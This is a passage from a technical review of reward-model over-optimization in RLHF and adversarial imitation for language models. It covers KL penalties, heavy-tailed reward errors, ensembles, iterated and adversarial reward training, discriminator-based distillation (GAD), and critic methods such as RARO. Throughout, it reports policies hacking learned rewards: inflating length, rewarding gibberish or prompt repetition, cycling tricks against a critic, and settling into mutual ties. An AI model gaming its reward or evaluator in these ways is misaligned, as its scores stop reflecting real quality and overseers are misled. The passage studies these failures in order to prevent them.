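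They also derive this rule from a simple model in which the gold scores of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move at most K nats from where it started, its expected improvement is no more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. The best a policy can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Moving the policy much further than log(pM) nats is pointless, because by then the limit comes from the data.

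The close fit is a little surprising, because in this model a comparison gives information only about the responses it involves, whereas a neural network generalizes from each comparison to similar responses. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M fits barely better than log M itself (they explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation). The difference is clearer for the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training, but they did not train any policies. The rule also covers only the height of the peak, not how steeply the gold score falls afterwards.

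### A fluent starting point

GAIL normally starts from a random policy and at most adds an entropy bonus, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well and adds a KL penalty for moving away from it. This penalty contains an entropy bonus like GAIL's, plus a log π₀ term that favours text the reference model was likely to write. Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near text that the reward model has seen.

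The log π₀ term matters a great deal for text. With only an entropy bonus of weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/β), whether or not the response is language. If nonsense strings all score 0 and outnumber sensible answers by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, sensible answers need a score of about 230β to make up half of the policy's output. A reference model that almost never writes nonsense removes this problem before training starts.

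Starting from a random policy therefore requires much more of the reward, which must be accurate for incompetent behaviour as well as good behaviour. GAIL handles this by training its discriminator on the policy's current behaviour. A frozen reward model isn't updated this way, and the reference model partly compensates, but only while the policy stays near it.

### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty is based on the average departure from the reference model, so a rare departure adds little to the penalty even if it is bizarre. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this makes the penalty useless. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error. Whether the penalty becomes useless depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

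Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference model then produces a response with an error above 10,000 once in 10¹² responses. A new policy could produce such responses once in every 1,000 and otherwise copy the reference model. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.001 × log 10⁹, or 0.02 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses would raise the average reward as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Since nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged, their average quality barely improves. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t) instead, the same gain in reward would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

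So when errors are heavy-tailed, no setting of the penalty can rule out this kind of hacking. Training won't necessarily find a policy that does this, and a cap on the reward would remove the incentive. But a cap could misrepresent the task when extreme outcomes matter, as they do in financial trading.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The best sequence from the search was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

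This is puzzling because they also prove that if light-tailed errors are independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, whereas the gold scores of Gao and colleagues fell. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling responses. Selecting for extreme scores then mostly finds middling responses with large errors. A KL penalty can slow this down but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

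### Why accuracy on the data is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which tend to come from the same policies as the training data. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model scores 99.9% of the reference model's responses correctly but overrates the other 0.1% by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points. But with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the overrated responses by exp(10), about 22,000, and produces them 96% of the time.

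Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar gap in real reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds, fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, and repeated this at three sizes. The 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. The models disagreed even more after the researchers trained a policy on one of them.

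The same problem appears in theory. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, in a simple linear setting, the reward that best fits the comparisons approaches the true one as data accumulate, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant responses.

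Held-out accuracy still has some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally robust to optimization, whether that loss comes from model size or from the amount of training data. But their reward models all came from one family, and the labels contained no human inconsistency.

### Ensembles

Being pessimistic requires knowing where a reward model is unreliable. One option is to train several models and see where they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did with three networks in 2017. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied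 the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores eliminated over-optimization, while averaging the scores still led to over-optimization with noisy labels. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final score considerably.

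Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got more modest results. In one test on summaries, they used each reward model or ensemble to choose among several samples from the starting policy, then used a larger reward model to judge whether the chosen summary beat an ordinary one.

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five, with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
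| Five, each pretrained separately | 90% |

Pretraining each model separately is expensive, but it makes the models more likely to make different mistakes. *UMM-RM*-style alternatives save money by sharing most of one network or averaging the models' parameters, but this may make the models more alike.

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model but matters in an ensemble, where each model may learn a different constant. If one model scores two responses 5 and 6 while another scores them 1 and 0, the lowest score always comes from the second model, perhaps only because of its constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

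An ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful chat assistants, and about half of the resulting answers were lists, both with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models and with most single reward models. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, so the labels did not favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that, far from the data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction and therefore agree with each other.

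Xu and Denil had found both the remedy and its limit with a simulated walker in 2019, four years before the experiments on language models. But they used frozen reward models fitted to labelled states, not discriminators.

### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also deal with unfamiliar responses by collecting comparisons of them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If a developer splits a training run of length d into k equal parts and fits a new reward model before each, the gold score should end up βd log k higher. At the peak in the earlier example, four rounds would add about 2.0 points to a score of 1.5. Each extra round adds less: the second adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances covered in the rounds add up.

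In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. In each round they generated responses with the latest policy, had a gold model with 7 billion parameters compare them, fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, although some over-optimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

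The best reward models were trained on the comparisons from all the rounds together. Pooling also adds data, which helped, so this result alone doesn't prove that old comparisons are useful. With the amount of data fixed, sampling from every round worked only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. Even a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, prevented the collapse, so newer comparisons helped even without extra data.

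Imitation researchers had arrived at much the same method. DAgger in 2010, AIRL in 2017 and the best runs of Orsini and colleagues in 2021 all used data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. The parallel is closer than the one for ensembles because both the problem (a reward fitted to the wrong stage of training) and the remedy are similar.

GAIL trains the same policy from start to finish, whereas Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by resetting the policy to the original model at the start of each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, and in one such set-up the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The length of the rounds may explain the difference. GAIL updates its discriminator after every small change to the policy, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000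 PPO steps on each fixed reward model, with a very weak KL penalty. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed that more rounds would mean shorter ones, so these experiments don't test it directly.

The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models. Larger reward models narrowed the gaps between some methods, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

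### Training on deliberate attacks

A developer can train a second policy to look for a reward model's errors instead of waiting for the first policy to find them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave an attacking policy a high reward for responses that the target reward model scored well and a second reward model scored badly. The attacker quickly found faults in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and a 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked for these three models, respectively.

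The researchers then added about 1,000 of the attacks to the training data of a smaller reward model, each as the rejected half of a pair with an ordinary response, which required no new human labels. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. The best policy during training was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was stability. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

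This remedy is the most like GAIL of these, because it automatically labels a policy's responses as worse. Xu and Denil had shown that this is dangerous when some of those responses are good. Bukharin and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping only attacks on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, but this filter misses any fault that both models share. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to each other.

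The attacks also raise a doubt about gold rewards. The gold reward in Bukharin and colleagues' simulated experiments was the same 70-billion-parameter model that had failed to detect gibberish. A gold model can score ordinary answers well enough and still misjudge the outputs of a strong optimizer.

### Length and other shortcuts

The best-documented shortcut in RLHF is to write longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent it by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but it appeared anyway. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model gave the edited version a higher score. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while people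 preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Length was only part of the reason that labellers liked the trained models' summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. But optimization can greatly exaggerate a small bias. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet training on an ensemble of reward models doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

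*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more heavily on length than larger ones.

The discriminators of Żołna and colleagues made a similar mistake when they identified demonstrations by the position of irrelevant blocks, an easy clue that correlated with the label. But length is partly relevant to quality, since a longer summary can cover more. A language model can also change the length of its summary at will, whereas the robot could not change where the blocks started.

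A discriminator trained alongside the policy would probably stop this exploit. Once the policy's summaries were twice as long as the human ones, the discriminator would use length to tell them apart, and the reward for extra length would fall. A frozen reward model keeps rewarding length, so the closest precedent in the robotics work is Xu and Denil's frozen reward, which kept rewarding a walker after it had stopped walking.

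## From 2017 to 2026: training language models against a discriminator

A discriminator that keeps learning alongside a language model should stop the model from earning reward by writing ever longer answers. Researchers tried such discriminators on text before RLHF became standard, largely gave up on them, and returned to them in 2025, so there is now some evidence on whether they prevent this.

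### Sentence generators before large language models

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes back through the pixels to the generator. This doesn't work for text, because the generator picks whole words, and a tiny change in its parameters usually doesn't change which words it picks. SeqGAN (2017) avoided the problem much as GAIL had for robots, by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as its reward. To score an unfinished sentence, it completed the sentence several times and averaged the discriminator's outputs.

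SeqGAN and most of its successors first trained the generator by maximum likelihood, which means teaching it to predict the next word of real sentences. The adversarial stage then tended to improve the sentences but make them less varied. Lowering a likelihood-trained model's sampling temperature, which makes likely words even likelier, is a simpler way to get the same effect. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared the two approaches over a range of temperatures and found that the likelihood-trained models wrote better sentences at the same level of variety. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* that adversarial methods had mostly fallen out of favour by the time of large language models.

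Pretraining removed part of the difficulty, because the generator now produces fluent text from the start and the discriminator can start as a copy of a language model instead of being trained from scratch.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Developers often want a small model, the student, to behave like a large commercial one, the teacher, when they can see only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. The usual method is behaviour cloning on that text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) instead. Their discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole response one score, D. It minimizes

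−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)),

which is the RLHF reward model's loss with the teacher always as the winner. The student learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses, eight in this case, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses that come out positive become more likely.

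The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first pass through the data, the student cloned the teacher's responses while the discriminator learned to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes followed. For the evaluation, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated the reference and the student's answer out of 10. The score is the student's share of the combined rating, so 50 means equal ratings. The teacher scored 51.7, and its responses averaged 329 tokens.

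| Student | Score before | Score, cloning | Score, GAD | Tokens, cloning | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |

The largest student scored higher than its teacher, which is odd for a method that only imitates. Length may be part of the reason. That student's responses were a third longer than the teacher's, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Chi and colleagues also chose each model's final checkpoint by GPT-4o score, considering only checkpoints with an acceptable response length. But human annotators agreed with the ranking. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up with the original or cloned model.

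The discriminator's warm-up mattered a good deal. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below plain cloning. Orsini and colleagues had similarly found that a cloned policy for simulated robots got worse as soon as it began training against a discriminator with random weights.

### Freezing the discriminator

The same paper comes closest to directly testing the claim that a learned reward fails when frozen and holds up when retrained. Chi and colleagues trained the student to imitate the teacher for one pass, then held the student fixed and trained a discriminator on its responses for two more passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student began to hack the reward, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no hacking over thousands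 of steps.

One would expect this result from the imitation literature, but the comparison has limitations. The two discriminators were trained on different schedules, so freezing was not the only difference. The reported sign of hacking is length, not a fall in a gold score. And a frozen discriminator, unlike a frozen model of human preferences, goes out of date even if it was perfect when training stopped.

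The weak KL penalty may matter as much as the freezing. Suppose the teacher gives long answers 30% of the time and the cloned student 20%. A perfect discriminator scores a long answer log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and a short one log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. Training then freezes these scores and applies a KL penalty, with weight β, when the student moves away from its cloned version. With β = 1, the best policy gives long answers with probability 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and short ones with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, which is the teacher's mix. With β = 0.1, it gives long answers 98% of the time.

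The exact match at β = 1 holds in general. If p is the teacher's distribution and π₀ the cloned student's, the best policy is π₀ · exp(log(p/π₀)), which equals p. A perfect frozen discriminator can therefore lead to perfect imitation if the penalty has the right weight. Chi and colleagues used a weight of 0.001. GRPO rescales the scores, so this figure is not directly comparable with β here, but it constrains the student very little. Their frozen run therefore combined an outdated reward with a very weak penalty, and separating the effects of the two would require an experiment that varied the penalty.

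### Keeping old responses in the discriminator's data

GAD trains its discriminator on the student's latest responses, not earlier ones. In 2017, Fu and colleagues kept samples from earlier rounds so that AIRL's discriminator would not forget them. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar remedy to text. It fills half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, which covers about 16 steps. The student still learns only from fresh responses, and the discriminator needs no more computation than before.

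Ma and colleagues prove that for text the best score is again the log density ratio, log(p(y)/q(y)), plus a constant for each prompt. Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the mix of student responses in the discriminator's data, so changing that mix changes the reward.

Their example has two kinds of response. The teacher gives the first kind 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time. If the only student responses the discriminator sees are from the current version, the first kind outscores the second by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each kind half the time, mixing old and new responses equally changes the student's shares to 35% and 65%, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward then depends less on any one version of the student.

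With GRPO, though, the smaller gap would change nothing in this example, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any two distinct scores into the same pair of numbers, however far apart they are. Ma and colleagues note that the pool affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores in a group. The pool can also lag behind the student. If the student reached the teacher's 80% while the pool was still at 50%, the first kind would keep an advantage of 0.77 when it should have none, and GRPO would scale that advantage up to full size. A pool only 16 steps deep should keep such lags short.

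The pool's benefit is clearer in an example where the student can answer correctly, invent facts or refuse unhelpfully. If an update moves the student from inventing facts to refusing, fresh data contain few invented facts, and a discriminator trained only on these data may stop penalizing them just before the student starts inventing facts again.

In tests with two students, three language models as judges and four sets of prompts, the pool beat GAD in all 24 combinations. The gains were modest, between 1.0 and 2.0 points when averaged over the prompt sets. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 50 to 51 means the student's answer goes from 8 to about 8.3. GAD's advantage over cloning also looked smaller in these tests than in the original paper. On held-out chatbot prompts, one judge gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student 49.1 after GAD and 48.9 after cloning.

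Training was also smoother with the pool, though the evidence comes from a single run of 748 updates. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses dropped below chance six times under GAD and once with the pool, and its lowest value rose from 41% to 46%. On average, the discriminator picked out the teacher's response about nine times in ten with or without the pool, so these students were far from the point where GAIL's reward becomes constant.

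### When all the student's responses score the same

GRPO learns from differences in score among the student's own responses, but the discriminator's loss compares each response only with the teacher's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can conflict. For a student score s and a teacher score t, the loss is log(1 + exp(s − t)). This curves upwards in s, so for a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses score the same. If the teacher's response scores 2, student scores of −1 and 1 give an average loss of 0.18, while two scores of 0 give 0.13.

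This doesn't contradict the density-ratio theorem. In the theorem, a response that the teacher often gives also appears among the winners, which raises its score. In practice, each prompt has one teacher response, and the student almost never reproduces it word for word, so the discriminator has to infer from other prompts which student responses are closer to the teacher's.

In about 8.5% of groups in a complete GAD run, the spread in scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. GRPO scales these small differences up to full size, along with the noise in them. When Cui and colleagues perturbed the processed scores with 10% noise, the top-scoring response changed in about a fifth of all groups. Doubling the number of responses per prompt hardly reduced the problem.

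The remedy has two parts. The first is a penalty on the discriminator that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The second, applied before the student's update, raises the standardized scores to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, which exaggerates the larger differences. With both parts, the share of narrow groups fell below 2%, and 10% noise changed the top response in about 9% of groups. With GPT-5 as the teacher, four small students gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points over GAD, with negligible extra computation. The parts work best together, and after one adversarial pass the penalty alone left the 3-billion-parameter student worse off than ordinary GAD.

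The penalty pushes scores apart even when the responses are equally good, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. The judges' higher marks suggest that the rankings were useful overall. But if the judges shared a fault with the discriminator, their marks could not show whether the student had found it.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a method called RARO to train models to reason from expert answers alone. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic sees that answer beside the expert's, reasons about the two, and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie.

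On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic wrongly picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all past answers. In the table, Countdown is the task of combining four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a set of varied mathematics problems. The figure for poems is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human original.

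| Task and model size | Cloning | RARO | Training on checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

These gains are in accuracy, so they can't come from answers that only look better to a judge. The critic also helped after training, when using it to choose among 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. This test reused the critic on the policy it was trained with, which is easier than using it to train a new policy.

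In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) wanted a reward that could score individual steps of reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, adds the policy's reasoning to the positive examples when its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative examples are reasoning that ends in a different answer and expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted. This labelling avoids the fault that Xu and Denil found in GAIL, where good behaviour counts as bad because the policy produced it. It also makes the method similar to rewarding correct answers, since an expert's answer is usually right.

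Unlike AIRL, R-AIRL leaves the policy's probability out of the discriminator. Its reward is the logit of an ordinary classifier, which Fanconi and colleagues applied at the last token only, at every fifteenth token, or at every token. With the best of these three settings, R-AIRL beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Scoring only the last token was usually best. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% when only the last token was scored, 70.1% with cloning, and 38.4% when every token was scored.

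In some runs, the learned reward rose but accuracy did not, more often when the scores were dense. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. Rising reward without rising accuracy is over-optimization or something close to it, and it happened even though the reward model was being trained throughout.

The rewards worked better for choosing among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples helped in 26 of 27 settings and raised the 38.4% policy to 55.7%. So a reward that had failed in training could still separate better answers from worse ones. Rewards learned with other models and on other datasets also helped choose among a cloned Qwen model's answers in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. But choosing from 16 samples moves a policy only about 1.8 nats from where it began, so it tests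 the reward much less severely than training a new policy on the frozen reward.

### A discriminator beside a task reward

A discriminator can also restrain a policy trained on another reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues trained a model to play chords along with a live melody, without access to the notes ahead. The main reward measured how well the chords and melody fit together, and the policy exploited it by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything. A KL penalty was not enough to prevent this.

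They added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with real ones, and gave the policy GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), on top of the main one. Repetitive chords get less of the discriminator reward because they are easy to tell from real accompaniment, while chords that sound real but ignore the melody get less of the main reward. To keep the discriminator from improving much faster than the policy, the researchers updated it once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only while the policy's average discriminator reward was above 1 (D of about 0.63). In simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians, the resulting model produced more varied chords, fit the melody better and adapted faster than one trained without the discriminator.

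The discriminator serves the same purpose as a KL penalty, but it compares the policy with real data, whereas the usual penalty compares it with a reference model, including any faults that model has. If the policy's reward were a perfect discriminator's logit, the average reward would be minus the KL divergence from the policy to the real data. A discriminator needs examples instead of a reference model, but it has to learn the comparison and can learn it incorrectly.

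*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned reward with a check on the final answer. It adapts guided cost learning, the 2016 method that weights each sampled path by exp(reward) divided by the policy's probability of producing it. These weights are hard to use on long texts because a single response can dominate an update. If two responses have the same reward but their log-probabilities differ by 20, the less probable one gets about 500 million times the weight of the other.

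They also found adversarial training unstable at first. It became steadier when they treated the policy's correct solutions as extra expert data and used only its failures as negative examples. The demonstrations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they gave the learned reward a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1 alongside the answer check. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 41.6% on mathematics and 39.8% on coding, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% for the answer check alone. The learned reward did not preserve variety, however. The policy's entropy, which measures variety, fell from 0.80 to 0.11, about as far as with the answer check alone (0.12).

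In the paper's relearning test, the researchers froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy from the original base model, on a different set of mathematics problems and without checking its answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with the check. This is the best evidence so far that an adversarially learned reward for language models can survive freezing, and it contrasts sharply with GAD. The reward may have survived because the weights in guided cost learning are meant to make it independent of the current policy, or because the labels drew on correctness as well as authorship. The experiment does not show which of these mattered, and it tested the frozen reward only on a policy that started from the same base model as the first.

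### Why AIRL's guarantee does not apply to text

AIRL's guarantee of transfer requires that the reward depend only on the state and that the environment be decomposable. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. The following derivation, which is original to this reference, shows that text fails the second condition and that, for text, the first places no restriction on the reward.

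Wu, Zhu and colleagues define the state in the standard way, as the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Removing the last token gives the only possible previous state, so the states form a tree. Two states are linked only if they are different one-token continuations of the same text. "The cat" is linked to "The dog", but no chain of links connects it to "The" or "A cat".

To see what this does to the learned reward, recall that AIRL fits g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), hoping that g will equal the true reward r. Let δ = h − V. The two expressions agree on every step only if

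g(s) − r(s) = δ(s) − γδ(s′).

The left side does not depend on s′, so δ must be the same for every state that can follow s. If all states are linked, δ is the same everywhere, and g equals r up to a constant. In a tree, δ only has to agree among the continuations of one text. Call that shared value d(s), and write s⁻ for the text s without its last token. Then

g(s) = r(s) + d(s⁻) − γd(s),

and d can be any function at all. With γ = 1, for instance, g could take 5 points from the partial text "The" and give them back at each of its continuations.

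This ambiguity doesn't change the total reward of a complete response, so it does no harm to a policy trained on whole responses. But it makes the score of a single token hard to interpret, because an equally good fit could put the reward earlier or later. R-AIRL avoids this problem when it scores every token, because its classifier estimates the chance that the whole line of reasoning belongs with the positive examples, given the text so far. A sharp drop in this estimate can mark a mistake. In a test with one inserted error per solution, the largest drop came within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

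Because the state includes the last action, any reward for adding token a to text s can instead be given one step later, divided by the discount factor γ, for being in the state "s followed by a". A state-only reward can therefore contain the expert's entire log-policy, which the restriction to states was meant to exclude.

This loss matters little for plain text, where the dynamics never change, but it matters more for an agent that uses tools, because a tool may start to return different results. If the agent's state is the full transcript, the states still form a tree. A designer would have to define the state more coarsely, for example as the current contents of a code repository, so that different histories could lead to the same state.

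### Can the policy and the evaluator share an exploit?

Updating the evaluator does not guarantee that it becomes stricter. Training might reach a point where the policy keeps producing some pattern, the evaluator keeps scoring it highly, and nothing pushes either network to change.

The labels used to train a discriminator discourage shared exploits because they record who wrote each response, which the policy can't change. If the teacher shows a habit in one of every 10,000 responses and the student shows it in half, the optimal discriminator's score for that habit includes log(0.0001/0.5), or about −8.5. A shared exploit can therefore last only if the discriminator fails to learn the difference, forgets it, or gets a higher reward for ignoring it.

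RARO shows how forgetting can happen. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers, the policy cycled through tricks that temporarily worked on the critic. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung wildly, and eventually the critic output a tie every time, which stopped progress. The best checkpoint from this run solved 35.4% of DeepMath problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method at the same model size.

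The tie option gives the critic and the policy an incentive to stop competing. When the critic can't tell two answers apart, each earns 0.5 on average if the critic guesses, but the critic earns 0.55 and the policy 0.6 if the critic declares a tie. In a variant whose critic gave its verdict without reasoning first, the critic declared a tie every time, whatever the quality of the answers. A high tie rate doesn't prove that training has failed, though. In the full method, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time, and accuracy on checked problems still improved. Removing the tie option made results worse.

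On poems, where no program can check the result, the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated. GPT-5's ratings also oscillated, though they rose overall. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may score very different answers highly at different points in training. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from exploitation and how much from the variety of good poems.

GAD failed to learn a difference between the students' responses and the teacher's, or at least to act on it. On the main test set, the five students trained on GPT-5-Chat wrote responses averaging 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, although length is among the easiest things for a discriminator to measure. Co-training prevented the runaway growth to 1,300 tokens but did not remove this gap.

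There are also exploits that no amount of discriminator training would remove. If the teacher flatters its users or confidently states falsehoods, the discriminator will give a lower score to a student that doesn't do so equally often, because that student is a worse imitation. Human comparisons can correct such habits, provided the raters notice them.

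## New prompts, new policies, and hacking without a learned reward

AIRL's rewards had to keep working when the dynamics changed, such as when a robot lost the use of two legs. In single-turn text the dynamics never change, but the prompts, the policy that writes the responses, and how long that policy trains on the reward can. Agents that use tools do face new dynamics, for example when a developer changes which files an agent can edit.

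### New prompts and new responses

A reward model's errors do harm where the policy trains, which may be far from the reward model's data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes the prompts on which people gave preferences from the prompts on which the policy later trains. Let w be how many times as often a prompt and response occur together in policy training as in the reward model's data. Then w is a ratio for the prompt multiplied by a ratio for the response, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

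average size of the error in policy training ≤ √(average of w × mean squared error on the data).

Here w is averaged over policy training. Suppose the reward model's typical error on its own data is 0.1 points. If policy training concentrates on prompts that are 4 times rarer in that data, and on responses that are 25 times rarer, the limit rises tenfold, to 1 point. This is a worst case, but optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates, so training can come closer to it than a random shift would.

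Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, kept the kind of prompt the same and varied the responses. They labeled comparisons with a large public reward model, which they treated as the true reward. Some comparisons were between responses from the policy they planned to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. The table gives the accuracy of five reward models trained on different mixtures of these comparisons.

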